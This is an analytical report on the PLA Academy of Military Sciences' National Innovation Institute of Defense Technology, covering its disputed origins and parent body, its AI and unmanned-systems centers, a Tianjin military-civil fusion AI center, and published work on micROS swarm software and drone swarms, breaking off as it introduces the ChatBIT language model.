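# The PLA's National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology and its AI research

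## Founding, research centers and leaders: official and personnel sources

The National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (国防科技创新研究院, NIIDT) is part of the Academy of Military Sciences (军事科学院, AMS), the highest research institution of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It works on artificial intelligence, unmanned systems and newer fields including quantum technology and biotechnology. The institute took its present form in the 2017 reorganization of Chinese military research. It discloses little about itself. Most of what outsiders know about its structure comes from a few Chinese notices and press reports and from a handful of English-language analysts, who disagree on some basic points, including which body oversees it.

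The Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party and state body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA, which is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. China's Ministry of National Defense commands no forces and deals mainly with foreign militaries and the press, but some English-language accounts credit it with creating NIIDT's centers.

The AMS opened in 1958, and its main job has been to write doctrine, the internal guidelines for how forces fight at every level from tactics to strategy. In 2019, Joel Wuthnow, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, described the academy's work and its overhaul in China Brief's *China’s “New” Academy of Military Science*. AMS scholars also draft China's defense white papers, publish the journal *China Military Science* and write *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard reference on Chinese military thought. The 2013 edition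 of that book had almost nothing on AI, robotics or quantum computing. Wuthnow attributes this partly to the technologies being new and partly to organization, since the people who wrote doctrine had little if any contact with the PLA's scientists and engineers.

Interest in AI rose quickly after that. Within months of the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the CMC's Joint Operations Command Center argued that the result showed AI's potential for command and decision-making, according to *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), by the American analyst Gregory Allen for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The PLA expects a stage of warfare it calls intelligentization (智能化), in which AI is built into weapons, command and operations. It follows mechanization and then informatization, the spread of sensors, networks and data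 links through the force. Xi called for faster military intelligentization in his report to the Party Congress in October 2017.

Chinese military scholars differ on how much machines should decide, according to Kania's *Minds at War*, an article on the PLA's interest in brain science and biotechnology. Some warn against autonomous decision-making. Others expect command to be automated at the tactical level but want humans to keep control of strategic decisions.

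### The reorganization of 2017

The first round of Xi's military reforms, in late 2015 and 2016, broke up the PLA's four general departments (the headquarters for staff work, political work, logistics and armaments) and set up a new joint command structure. The second round, in 2017, changed the lower-level force structure, military schools and research bodies. A high-level commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC) set principles for military research across the PLA, but focused on the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS).

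In July 2017 Xi presented new flags to the leaders of the AMS, the National Defense University and the Changsha-based National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main science and engineering university. He told the AMS to bring military theory and military technology closer together and to become a world-class research institution. The AMS and the National Defense University also dropped one grade, from theater command leader to deputy theater command leader, in the system that sets the relative standing of PLA organizations. The change probably did the academy little harm because, as Wuthnow points out, it still reported directly to the CMC.

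The CMC also appointed a new kind of president to the academy, Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, who had a doctorate in engineering, was known for his work in supercomputing and AI, and had been president of NUDT. Major General He Fuchu, a vice president of the academy, came from the PLA's medical research academy and worked on genomics. Kania takes the two appointments as evidence that the PLA gave those technologies high priority.

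The academy then changed its internal structure. It gained six institutes, covering military medicine, systems engineering, chemical defense, defense engineering, military law and, at NIIDT, defense technology innovation. All but the military law institute were mainly technical. The academy consolidated its existing theory departments into two more institutes, the War Institute and the Military Political Work Institute. It also had a graduate department, an evaluation center and an information center.

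The AMS hired 120 young civilian researchers from science and engineering programs in 2017 and began a second round of hiring in mid-2018. Xi visited in May 2018, praised the academy's results and asked for more attention to turning research into combat power. That same month PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, reported that the AMS had more than 3,300 research tasks under way and had sent over 100 high-end reports to its superiors. These figures cover activity across the whole academy and don't show NIIDT's share.

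The academy's descriptions of itself have the same limit. In an introduction that Peking University posted in 2021, the AMS (军事科学院, 2021) claimed 25 members of China's two national academies, six state key laboratories and more than 200 military and provincial ones. It listed life sciences, big data, new energy and special materials among the fields where it led the country or came close. It did not list AI or mention NIIDT.

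### A new institute or an old one?

The two main English accounts of the institute's origin seem to conflict. Wuthnow writes in China Brief that all six technical institutes belonged to the former general departments before they were transferred to the AMS. Kania writes that the AMS "launched" NIIDT, which implies that the AMS founded it.

The academy's Systems Engineering Institute, a sister institute, gives its founding date as September 2017 in a recruitment notice and counts its prizes from then (军事科学院系统工程研究院, 2026). But according to Wuthnow, it is one of the six institutes that the academy took over from elsewhere. An official founding date of 2017 is therefore weak evidence that an institute was built from scratch.

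The medical institute's predecessor was the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which He Fuchu used to run, but neither analyst names a predecessor for NIIDT. Wuthnow's statement covers the six institutes as a group, and he adds only that innovative projects were already under way in the predecessor organizations. Allen's CNAS report dates NIIDT's first two centers to early 2018, several months after the reorganization, which sounds more like a new institute than a renamed one. One guess that would fit all three accounts is that the AMS set up a new institute around people and projects that already existed in other parts of the PLA.

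### The research centers

Kania describes NIIDT as a group of smaller research institutes working on unmanned systems, artificial intelligence and "frontier interdisciplinary" technologies (前沿交叉), in which she includes biotechnology and quantum technology. In his CNAS report, Allen names two units, the Unmanned Systems Research Center and the Artificial Intelligence Research Center, both in Beijing. He doesn't mention a third, but his subject was AI, so the omission is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

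Allen also describes the work in more detail than the other source does. He writes that the AI center's staff did basic research on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. They applied machine learning to robotics, wireless communications, cybersecurity and the networking of swarms, which are groups of unmanned vehicles that coordinate without an operator steering each one. He thought the center probably also did classified work for the military and the intelligence services. That is a reasonable supposition about a military laboratory, but he offers no evidence. He lists no projects for the unmanned systems center.

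Recruitment notices are normally a good source of further detail, because even secretive employers have to give applicants some information. Those from the Systems Engineering Institute list three academicians, research across 32 disciplines, five doctoral programs, two national defense key laboratories and an office telephone number. No comparable notice from NIIDT has been found.

In September 2024, the Academy of Military Sciences offered places to graduating students from leading universities, who would enter the army and continue their studies at the academy (军事科学院, 2024). The call for applicants listed AI among the academy's new fields of research, along with science and technology strategy and "frontier interdisciplinary technologies". Kania gives the same Chinese phrase as this last field for the third part of NIIDT. The recruiting team builds systems for testing AI, tracing the origin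 of computer code and detecting software vulnerabilities, and it helps to write standards for supply-chain security.

The team could plausibly belong to NIIDT's AI center, the Systems Engineering Institute or the academy's evaluation center. It did not name its institute, and its contact details are a surname, a mobile number and an address at a free commercial email service. The notice is decent evidence that the AMS trains young officers to test AI systems, but it does not show whether NIIDT is involved. The academy's partnership with an AI center in Tianjin is better documented, in the records of the local government there.

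### Which body the centers belong to

In the CNAS report, Allen calls NIIDT "an NUDT subsidiary", and his heading for the passage puts both centers under the university. He and Kania agree that the centers are part of NIIDT but disagree about whether NIIDT belongs to NUDT in Changsha or to the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing.

*Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, gives a third version, in which the Ministry of National Defense founded the two centers. It does not mention NUDT in that connection. Allen also names the ministry as the founder in a heading. The two statements are similar enough that the later one may repeat the earlier. If so, it adds no independent support.

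The evidence favors placing the institute under the AMS rather than NUDT. Wuthnow, working from Chinese press reports on the reorganization, lists 国防科技创新研究院 among the academy's new institutes. Kania gives the same Chinese name and parent institution. Ruihao Li, an assistant professor at the institute, also gives an affiliation under the AMS, and self-reported affiliations are usually reliable. Allen places the institute under NUDT but cites no document for this. In his only note to the passage, he adds that Dai Huadong, the head of the AI center, was also a professor at NUDT's College of Computer Science.

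That note may well explain the error. One of the two center heads had a post at NUDT, and the president of the AMS had previously run the university. The Chinese names of the university (国防科技大学) and the institute (国防科技创新研究院) also begin with the same four characters. Allen drew on four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and on meetings with people including leaders of military AI research organizations. He does not say whether he met anyone from NIIDT. A visitor who met NUDT professors running a new institute in Beijing could easily have concluded that the university owned it.

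If this is what happened, it gives little reason to doubt the rest of his account. Such conversations are a better source for names and rough headcounts than for lines of authority.

### Staff and leaders

Allen writes in his CNAS report that each center had a research staff of over 100 about a year after its creation. He combines them for a total of more than 200, which he ranks among the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organizations in the world. The limit to government organizations matters because some companies had larger staffs. SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, had roughly 600 full-time researchers at the time, and Google's DeepMind had around 700 staff of all kinds. Allen's total also counts everyone in the unmanned systems center as an AI researcher, so it may be too high.

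The whole AMS hired 120 civilians in 2017. Even if NIIDT had taken all of them, they would have filled little more than half of the places in its two centers. Unless the 2018 hiring round was far larger, many of the researchers must have moved from existing military units, most likely NUDT. The staff figure for the two centers is nearly useless as a guide to the institute's present size, because it describes early 2019, when both were still growing.

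The names of the center heads come from the same report, which lists Dai Huadong for artificial intelligence and Yan Ye for unmanned systems as of February 2019. It is unclear whether either still holds the post. None of these accounts mentions NIIDT's director.

The last AMS president named in open sources is General Yang Xuejun. The political commissar, who represents the Party and shares authority with the president, is General Ling Huanxin. Neither man's position is certain in late 2026. In August, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported observers' view that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many senior PLA posts during Xi's anti-corruption drive. The AMS could be affected, though nothing public confirms this.

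### What official sources leave out

On July 29, 2026, PLA Daily ran a long interview about AI with an AMS researcher, Zhang Shuangxi. *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* (李, 李 and 程, 2026) gives Zhang's full name but identifies his employer only as 军事科学院某院, "a certain institute" of the academy. This doesn't establish that he works at NIIDT. NIIDT is the natural guess for an AI specialist, but the academy's 2017 structure had eight institutes, and more than one of them has a use for AI.

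Zhang mentions no PLA program. He describes the shift from informatization to intelligentization as a move from transmitting information quickly to having machines analyze it and make predictions themselves, with weather forecasting as his example. The applications he discusses are civilian: government services, medical imaging, factory inspection and traffic. When he turns to military matters, he talks about other countries. He puts the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request for unmanned systems at more than $13 billion and says Russia has rapidly improved the battlefield survival of its intelligent equipment.

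He is franker about weaknesses. He considers China level with the world's best in AI overall and ahead in some areas, but says it still lacks depth in basic theory and original algorithms, falls short in high-end chips and sensors, and leaves too many results in the laboratory. His remarks show what the PLA is content to have an AMS scientist say publicly about AI, but very little about what his institute does.

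The missing name is not a sign of special secrecy around NIIDT, since PLA Daily treats other research units the same way. In November 2026, *从“大师主讲”到“青年登台”,青年人才方阵何以加速崛起* (周, 王 and colleagues, 2026) profiled the young scientists of a Rocket Force unit, calling it only "a certain unit" (某部) and identifying most of its staff by surname and job title. The newspaper is more open about NUDT, at least when it is celebrating someone's achievements. A profile by 楚 (2026), *循着这5个独特的数字，读懂王戟的“数字人生”*, names the university, the software scientist Wang Ji, his doctoral supervisor and his specialty, software reliable enough for ships and spacecraft. Anonymity may also be less practical for NUDT because it needs to attract students.

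Researchers who publish abroad have to give an affiliation, and there the institute does appear by name. The trouble is that 国防科技创新研究院 has no single English form. At least four are in use:

| English name | Who uses it | Parent body given |
|---|---|---|
| National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology | Allen, for CNAS | NUDT |
| National Innovation Institute for Defense Technology | Kania | AMS |
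| National Defense S&T Innovation Institute | Wuthnow, in China Brief | AMS |
| National Academy of Defense Technology Innovation | Ruihao Li, a researcher at the institute | AMS |

The institute's English name probably has other variants, since authors translate it themselves. The name of its parent, the AMS, also varies between "Academy of Military Sciences" and "Academy of Military Science". A count of the institute's publications under a single English name will therefore be too low. Papers whose authors list only the AMS as their employer are harder to attribute, because any of its institutes could have produced them.

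## The Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center: local government records

NIIDT's own centers are in Beijing, but the AMS also has a partner in Tianjin, a large port city just to the southeast that ranks administratively as a province. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, writes that an AI center there, set up in partnership with the AMS, works on autonomy and on coordinating unmanned systems, including undersea drones. Chinese local governments tend to publish more about their projects than the PLA does about its laboratories. Tianjin's documents contain much more about what the city government wanted from the military than about the center itself.

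### Why a city would work with a military academy

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the military. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the goal is a defense industry like that of the United States, in which private companies supply the military with advanced technology and find commercial uses for military inventions. AI suits this policy because so much of the expertise is civilian. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) treats it as key to Beijing's plans for a military that can outmatch its rivals.

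Tianjin had a substantial technology industry to offer. Its firms made Phytium processors and the Kylin operating system, and a state-owned factory in the city built Long March rockets. Kylin is a fair example of how the bargain can work, since NUDT originally developed the system and a Tianjin company then took over its development and sale. The industry was still active in May 2026, when the Tianjin Economic-Technological Development Area (TEDA), an industrial zone, carried a report naming Kylin Soft, Phytium and the chip firm Hygon as leading companies in a local supply chain running from processors to supercomputers (TEDA's *Tianjin Builds Stronger Momentum in AI Industry*).

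The city was also looking for both civilian and military AI partners. According to China Daily's *AI Tianjin around the corner* (2017), the municipal government had just agreed with the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a civilian body, to set up an institute to study the AI industry and predict its development. The city's deal with the AMS a few months later fits that pattern and can be explained without a specifically military motive on the city's part.

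In return, Tianjin officials hoped for contracts and technology. They planned a platform on which local companies could bid for PLA research and production work, under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology and the CMC's science and technology body. They also wanted private firms to have access to defense laboratories and large military-industrial facilities.

The benefits to the academy are less explicit, and some of them are guesswork. Unlike Beijing, Tianjin has a coast, which is needed for testing undersea drones. A center outside the military chain of command could also hire civilian engineers more easily than the AMS. The academy already had a presence in the city, because the predecessor of its medical institute had a base for commercializing research in Binhai, Tianjin's coastal district.

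### The action plan for 2018 to 2020

Tianjin's government set out these aims in an action plan for military-civil fusion in "intelligent technologies", which CSET has summarized in English. The plan covered 2018 to 2020, with an outlook to 2025, and CSET rates it among the most detailed of many such local plans. By 2020 the city planned to have a joint military and civilian innovation platform serving six defense industries: aerospace, aviation, nuclear technology, ships, weapons and military electronics.

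The first of the plan's main tasks was to deepen strategic cooperation with the AMS, particularly in advanced AI. The plan listed "intelligent operating systems", unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) and the creation of a "military-civil fusion innovation center" as areas of work. The word "deepen" implies that the two sides were already working together. The subjects closely match NIIDT's research on robotics and unmanned systems, but CSET's summary mentions only the academy and none of its institutes.

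NUDT appears under a separate task, in which city officials wanted it and the PLA Information Engineering University to cooperate more with two other Binhai organizations. One of these, the Tianjin Binhai Civil-Military Integrated Innovation Institute (滨海新区军民融合创新研究院), is easy to mistake for the AMS's center in local records because their names are similar. The separate entries fit the view that the AMS and NUDT run separate research networks, despite any ties between their staff.

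The plan included a specific project based on NUDT's research, a center in Binhai to test and authenticate sensors and other Internet of Things devices for military and civilian customers. It listed the AMS first among its tasks but included no comparable project under the AMS's own name.

Several other projects overlap with Kania's account of the AI center. The plan listed underwater drones among its key projects and underwater gliders among the products to bring to market sooner. The gliders were to collect data on temperature, salinity and water quality. Such data has scientific uses, but it also matters to submarine warfare because temperature and salinity affect how sound travels in water. The city also wanted a control platform for unmanned surface vessels, combining radar, infrared and visible-light cameras, and the BeiDou satellite navigation system. CSET's summary does not assign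 any of this work to the AMS.

The same is true of the plan's entry on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. Researchers were to use machine learning to find patterns in brain activity, for example while a person looks at a visual stimulus, and then apply them to wheelchairs for disabled people, unmanned vehicles and automatic sniper rifles. They were expected to finish the research and begin commercialization, with markets in medicine, entertainment and what the plan called the integration of humans and weapons. The entry shows that a Chinese city was willing to put a brain-controlled rifle in a public industrial plan, but not that anyone built one or that the AMS asked for it.

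The plan lists several possible sources of funding but gives no sum for any project. According to a summary by CSET's translators, Tianjin would seek central government subsidies, draw on the Haihe Industry Fund, encourage banks to offer suitable products and allow qualified companies to issue bonds. The translators therefore slightly overstate the gap when they write in their introduction that the plan does not say how Tianjin would fund its objectives. The Haihe fund had 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) of government money and a target of 500 billion yuan more from outside investors. But its purpose was to promote advanced manufacturing across Tianjin, Beijing and Hebei province, so its size does not indicate the budget of one AI center.

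The plan also called for local officials and military officers to meet periodically to check progress, but it gave few details on how they would judge results. It is much better evidence of what the city's leaders thought worth promising in 2018 than of what they delivered.

### The center's name, date and projects

The best evidence that the center was more than a promise is in an endnote to Kania's paper, which cites two notices from TEDA. The zone announced a signing ceremony for the project on February 11, 2018. A second notice, dated February 22, 2019, concerned a strategic cooperation agreement between the center and 深之蓝 ("Deep Blue" in Kania's translation), a local maker of underwater robots. Kania's remark about undersea drones is probably based on this agreement.

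The center was therefore probably founded between the two dates. The signing ceremony marked an agreement to create the center, which may have had no staff or building yet. A year later, it was making its own agreements. NIIDT's first two research centers also date from early 2018, so the academy seems to have been setting up centers in Beijing and Tianjin at the same time.

A strategic cooperation agreement is weaker than a contract. In China, such agreements often state a general intention to work together and leave the details for later. The notice's title shows that the center and an underwater-robot company had a formal relationship, but not that they built a vehicle together or that the PLA bought one.

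The center's name has varied:

| Date | Name | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 天津人工智能军民融合创新中心 (Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Military-Civil Fusion Innovation Center) | TEDA notice cited by Kania |
| February 2019 | 天津（滨海）人工智能军民融合创新中心 (the same, with "Binhai" added) | TEDA notice cited by Kania |
| April 2020 | Tianjin Binhai Artificial Intelligence Military-Civil Fusion Center | Kania's own text |
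| September 2022 | Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center (TAIIC) | A journal article with authors from the AMS |

The last of these names very probably refers to the same organization as the others, though no document states this outright. The city, the field and the connection to the AMS all match, and the English name is what remains when "military-civil fusion" and "Binhai" are removed. The center may not have formally changed its name, since someone submitting an article to an international journal has an obvious reason to leave out a phrase that indicates military ties.

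Neither Kania nor CSET gives the center's legal form, funders, budget or number of staff. The center could be a company or a public institution (事业单位), a type of state-run body common in Chinese research. Its legal form affects who owns its inventions and who appoints its director. It is also unclear who signed for the local side. The partner was probably the zone's administration or the government above it, because TEDA published the notice and the ceremony took place in the zone.

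Local news can be much more specific about civilian projects. In November 2026 Tianjin Daily's *我市具身智能产业链加速成势* (2026) covered a new innovation center that the robot maker Unitree (宇树科技) had opened in the same zone. The newspaper named the company that runs the center and identified it as a wholly owned Unitree subsidiary registered in August 2026. It also described the center's first products, robots for inspecting power equipment and sorting parcels, and listed its partners, including the Port of Tianjin and Nankai University. This one article gives more information about the ownership of Unitree's center than Kania and CSET together give about the ownership of the AMS's center.

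### How close is the center to NIIDT?

The founding records connect the center to the AMS as a whole. The case for a particular tie to NIIDT depends on people.

Erwei Yin, who researches human-machine interfaces, lists his primary post as senior researcher at the Tianjin center. He also lists an associate professorship at the AMS's "National Academy of Defense Technology Innovation," one of the English names for NIIDT. This documents a link between the two organizations, but it is self-reported and covers only one person.

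A journal article by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *A novel silent speech recognition approach*, gives some support. It describes a way of recognizing words from muscle signals when a speaker makes no clear sound. Yin is one of the nine authors, whose institutions include the Tianjin center, Tianjin University and the "Defense Innovation Institute" of the AMS in Beijing. "Defense Innovation Institute" is not a usual translation of 国防科技创新研究院, but it is fairly safe to assume that it refers to NIIDT, the only AMS institute created in 2017 whose title refers to innovation.

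Ye Yan is another author. In Chinese order the name is Yan Ye, which is also the name of the man who headed NIIDT's unmanned systems center in early 2019. It is more likely than not that they are the same person, because the article also lists what appears to be NIIDT's affiliation. But two people can share a name, and silent speech is not closely related to drones. If they are the same person, the connection involves the institute's senior staff and is not limited to one researcher's second job.

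This evidence does not establish that the center is a branch of NIIDT. The institute may run it on the academy's behalf, which would explain why Yin has posts at both. But the center could equally have its own management and give appointments to visiting NIIDT researchers, as universities do. Other AMS institutes may also send people. A shared affiliation does not show who chose the research topic, who paid for it or who will use the result. Joint patents would be more informative, because a patent lists its owners, but neither Kania nor CSET cites any.

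The research topic offers a small clue about the city's plan. Silent speech recognition relies on muscles, not the brain, but it is part of the same broad effort to let people control machines without a keyboard or a voice. In 2022, researchers from the AMS and Tianjin University were working together on a subject close to one the city had promoted in 2018. The same circle of researchers may have produced the sniper rifle and the wheelchair, though no source connects them.

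### Is the center still active?

The 2022 article is good evidence that the center was operating that year. It is unclear whether it was operating in 2025 and 2026. Yin's description of his posts is undated, so he may have left one or both.

Tianjin's interest in the center's fields has continued. *The Action Plan for Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development in Tianjin* (Tianjin Municipal People's Government, 2025) set goals for 2025 to 2027, including combining AI with the city's "information and innovation" industry. That phrase is probably a literal translation of 信创, the Chinese term for replacing foreign information technology with domestic products. The term also covers the processors and operating systems in the 2018 plan.

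TEDA's robotics industry has also grown. Tianjin Daily valued the zone's robotics-related industry at nearly 13 billion yuan in November 2026 and reported a target of more than 18 billion for its embodied-AI sector by 2028. It named 深之蓝, the center's partner from 2019, as one of the zone's established robotics firms. Cooperation with the military may have contributed to that growth, but the newspaper credits companies, universities and the zone's own policies.

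Brain-computer interfaces also remain a priority, now described in civilian terms. Tianjin Daily's October survey of the city's research, *聚协同之力 启科创新程* (2026), describes a brain-computer interaction laboratory where a company was testing a flexible electrode. The electrode cuts the time needed to prepare and clean the equipment for a 64-channel brain recording from most of a day to five minutes. Its customers include Tsinghua University. The article also reports substantial progress in Tianjin's bid to host a national research platform in the field.

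Neither Tianjin Daily article mentions the AI center or the AMS. Because the center is a military partnership, this omission is much weaker evidence that it has closed or shrunk than it would be for a prominent civilian institution. A city newspaper has even less reason than PLA Daily to name military research units. The center may also have changed its name since 2022, in which case searches for the old name would miss it.

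## Swarms, robot software and language models: the published research

NIIDT's researchers publish some of their work in journals and at international robotics conferences. micROS, software for running groups of robots, has the longest public history of their projects. A team at NUDT started it before NIIDT took its present form, and several team members later continued the work at the institute. Institute staff have also worked on counter-drone technology and helped adapt an American language model for military use, a case that made international news. The papers reflect the staff's skills and interests fairly well, but they leave out much of the institute's program because classified projects don't appear in journals.

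### micROS

A robot operating system runs on top of an ordinary operating system, such as Windows or Linux, and handles jobs that most robots share, like passing camera images to the program that interprets them. The best known is the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS). In *micROS*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2016) objected that ROS and its competitors mainly served people building individual robots. They designed an extension of ROS to manage a whole group of robots.

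All nine authors worked at a supercomputing laboratory at NUDT in Changsha, and the university's own programs paid for the research. The first two, Yang Xuejun and Dai Huadong, later headed the AMS and NIIDT's AI center respectively. The article credits "XY" as originator and chief designer, initials that fit both Yang (Xuejun Yang) and the corresponding author, Xiaodong Yi. Yang is more likely, since he was first author and later gave a keynote on the system.

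Every member of the group, or node, runs its own copy of micROS. A node can be a robot, a computer or a human operator. Each copy has a programming interface on top of a two-layer core. The lower layer manages resources, from sensors and processors to stored knowledge. The upper layer manages behavior in four modules: observe, orient, decide and act. These are the steps of the OODA loop, a model of decision-making in conflict by the American military strategist John Boyd. The designers added a collective version of each step.

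For observation, micROS describes robot *i* by a list of its abilities, (α<sub>i1</sub>c<sub>1</sub>, …, α<sub>im</sub>c<sub>m</sub>). Each *c* is a kind of perception, such as measuring distance, and each α measures how good the robot is at it. A second list records how much each ability matters to the task. The software compares the two lists, gives every robot a role and arranges the roles in a tree. It merges sensor data from the robots at each point on the tree, then combines the results into one picture. If the picture is poor, it changes the roles. Matching robots to roles is the hard part, and Yang and colleagues give no formula for it.

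The robots orient themselves using shared knowledge. Some of it is built in, such as communication protocols and the laws of motion. Some is one robot's experience that the others can look up, and some has to be extracted from all the existing knowledge by data mining. Memories fade unless a robot uses them, and the software moves fading memories to larger, slower storage and eventually deletes them.

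The decision module treats the situation as a game played by robots and people. Players who accept common rules can form a coalition, share information and make binding agreements. Otherwise, each pursues its own goal. In the article's example, rival teams of robots mine a resource. Each team estimates what the others can do and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. It then divides up the work and plans routes. People can set the rules or intervene in a decision, but the design does not require their approval before the robots act.

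The action module has several ways of keeping robots in formation. The robots can follow a leader, which may be another robot or a point such as the center of the group. Without a leader, they can follow three local rules: avoid collisions, match the speed and direction of neighbors, and stay close to the group.

The experiment was far narrower than the design. The team installed micROS on NUDT's soccer robots but reported measurements only for the goalkeeper, which used a Kinect depth camera to track the ball. With micROS instead of plain ROS, the largest deviation from the average interval between frames fell from about 38 milliseconds to 0.8. Yang and colleagues call this an improvement of two orders of magnitude, although it is closer to a factor of 49. Average processing time fell by 9.2 percent, from 40.3 to 36.6 milliseconds per frame. The team wrote that each frame had to be processed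 before the next one arrived, but the camera produced a new frame about every 33 milliseconds, so processing was still too slow on average.

These results are evidence of better timing on one robot. The tests didn't cover shared perception, shared knowledge or game-playing, and the authors called their design "high-level". The journal received the manuscript on November 13, 2016 and accepted it the next day. That would be very quick for a full peer review, though the first date may refer to a revised version.

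The team released working code. In June 2016, *New Package* (Wang, 2016) announced a programming framework for swarms that Wang's colleague Xuefeng Chang had written for ROS users. It let a programmer define a swarm, manage its membership and pass messages within it. The micROS project page dates the first official release of the full system to December 2016 and version 1.0.1 to December 2022. The long gap between such closely numbered versions may mean that the team lost interest in the public edition or kept later work to itself.

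The team's move from the university to the institute is well documented. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2016 article later wrote *Parallel Learning Architecture of micROS Powering the Ability of Life-Long Autonomous Learning* (Dai, Yi and colleagues, 2019), which gives their new address as 军事科学院国防科技创新研究院人工智能研究中心, the Artificial Intelligence Research Center of NIIDT at the AMS. That address is better evidence of where the center belongs than any analyst's account. The team's origins may have added to Allen's confusion about NUDT.

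Their 2019 article was about robots that keep learning after deployment and adapt to their surroundings. It added two concepts to micROS: an "actor" (角色, literally "role"), which represents a robot's behavior in the control software, and a "semantic situation" graph, which organizes the data passing through the system. The authors also worked on controlling collective behavior and on wireless networks that robots form among themselves, without fixed infrastructure. They reported trying the system in several scenarios.

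Two conference papers continued the project. *An Actor-based Programming Framework for Swarm Robotic Systems* (Yi, Di and colleagues, 2020) applied the actor concept to swarms. *micROS.BT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented a framework using behavior trees, a common way of programming robots and video-game characters. A behavior tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, so a robot might check its battery, then look for obstacles, then continue searching. In an event-driven version, a change in the situation triggers a new check, so the robot doesn't have to run through the whole tree constantly.

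Both papers are very probably NIIDT work. Dai, Xiaodong Yi, Yanzhen Wang and Yang Xuejun are named as authors on both, and all four had listed the institute as their affiliation in 2019. Ruihao Li of NIIDT also co-wrote the first. Yang may have contributed little more than his name, but his inclusion suggests that swarm software had support at the top of the academy.

However, listed affiliations can be out of date. The conference listing for Yang's 2018 keynote, *micROS: The New Brain of Robots*, still gave his affiliation as NUDT after he had moved to the AMS. In the abstract, he described AI as shifting from individual intelligence to group intelligence, in which many "low-level" agents together make up a "high-level" one.

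### Swarms that learn by trial and error

In the 2016 design, people write most of the rules for how robots cooperate. Multi-agent reinforcement learning replaces many of those rules with training. Several software agents try actions, usually in a simulator, and receive a shared reward when the group does well. Over many attempts, they learn to favor the actions that led to higher rewards.

The usual arrangement is centralized training with decentralized execution, as *Information Bottleneck for Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in UAV Swarms* (2026) explains. During training, the learning program can use information about the entire situation, including what every drone is doing. In use, each drone chooses its actions based on its own observations and any messages it receives. This suits swarms because they often can't rely on a link to a central controller.

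A shared reward makes it hard to tell what each drone contributed. One family of methods, value decomposition, splits the team's value into parts for the individual agents. The simplest version adds the parts together, which can fail even in a tiny problem. The following example is hypothetical and not taken from the papers.

Two drones must each search area A, worth 5 points, or area B, worth 3. An area counts only once, so they should split up.

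| Choice | Real team score | Best additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both search A | 5 | 7 |
| One searches each area | 8 | 6 |
| Both search B | 3 | 5 |

The estimates come from averaging over the four equally weighted outcomes, counting a split twice because either drone can take A. The overall average is 6. The team averages 6.5 when a given drone picks A and 5.5 when it picks B, so each choice of A seems to add half a point and each choice of B to subtract half a point, whatever the other drone does. Both drones therefore choose A, and the team scores 5 instead of 8, because a sum can't represent how the value of A depends on whether the other drone is already there.

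One solution is to judge the drones' choices jointly. MADDPG, a widely used algorithm, gives each agent one network that picks actions and another, called a critic, that scores them during training. The critic's score depends on every agent's actions and does not have to be a sum of separate values. If the first drone is searching A, the critic can learn that the second would earn the team 5 points by joining it and 8 by going to B. The role assignment in micROS is another solution, because the drones would receive different jobs before they set out.

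*MW-MADDPG* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted this algorithm for drone swarms that face varied missions and have little time to retrain. The researchers first trained the system on different tasks to find a starting point from which it could learn a new one quickly, a technique called meta-learning. Their program automatically weighted each training run to avoid biasing that starting point. It also prioritized past experiences for reuse in training, based on the immediate reward and how far the outcome differed from the prediction.

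The article lists affiliations with the AMS graduate school, the Air Force Engineering University and a numbered PLA unit, but not with NIIDT. It shows that people connected to the academy work on swarms that learn, but it adds no evidence about NIIDT's own program. The evidence for that program is strongest on the software that organizes a swarm.

The military purpose is often explicit in this field. *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method of UAV Swarm for Attack-Defense Confrontation*, published in 2023, describes a task in which a drone swarm has to destroy an enemy within a time limit and protect its own base. It lists game theory and expert systems (programs that follow rules written by specialists) among the older approaches to the problem. The decision module of micROS, which searches for a Nash equilibrium, is closer to these older approaches.

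Success in such a contest is hard to interpret when the researchers also design the enemy. In May 2026 a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University reported a 100 percent kill rate for a simulated swarm that kept hunting despite jamming. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) was highly skeptical of that figure. A simulator leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, such as an unfamiliar jammer or an opponent who adapts. A real swarm also has to cope with wind, dead batteries and faulty radios. The goalkeeper experiment, though modest, used a physical robot.

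NIIDT has also worked on defending against drones. *The 3rd Anti-UAV Workshop & Challenge* (2023), the report on a competition in tracking drones on video, lists the institute as its first affiliation. Affiliations normally follow author order, so the first author was probably from NIIDT. A defender has to keep a small, fast-moving drone in view before jamming it or shooting it down, but airports also need to track drones.

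The report lists 19 affiliations, including the National University of Singapore, the University of Amsterdam and Alibaba. Reports on such competitions often include the entrants as authors, so the list is not necessarily evidence of extensive foreign collaboration with a PLA laboratory. An entrant from Amsterdam may only have submitted a tracking program and described how it worked.

### ChatBIT

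NIIDT's best-known connection to language models is a 2024 Chinese article whose English title is "Large Language Model-Driven Open-Source Intelligence Cognition". It is about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions and open-source intelligence (intelligence from public material). The article's authors were Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin, Wei Shunping, Geng Guotong, Li Weiwei and Li Yugang.

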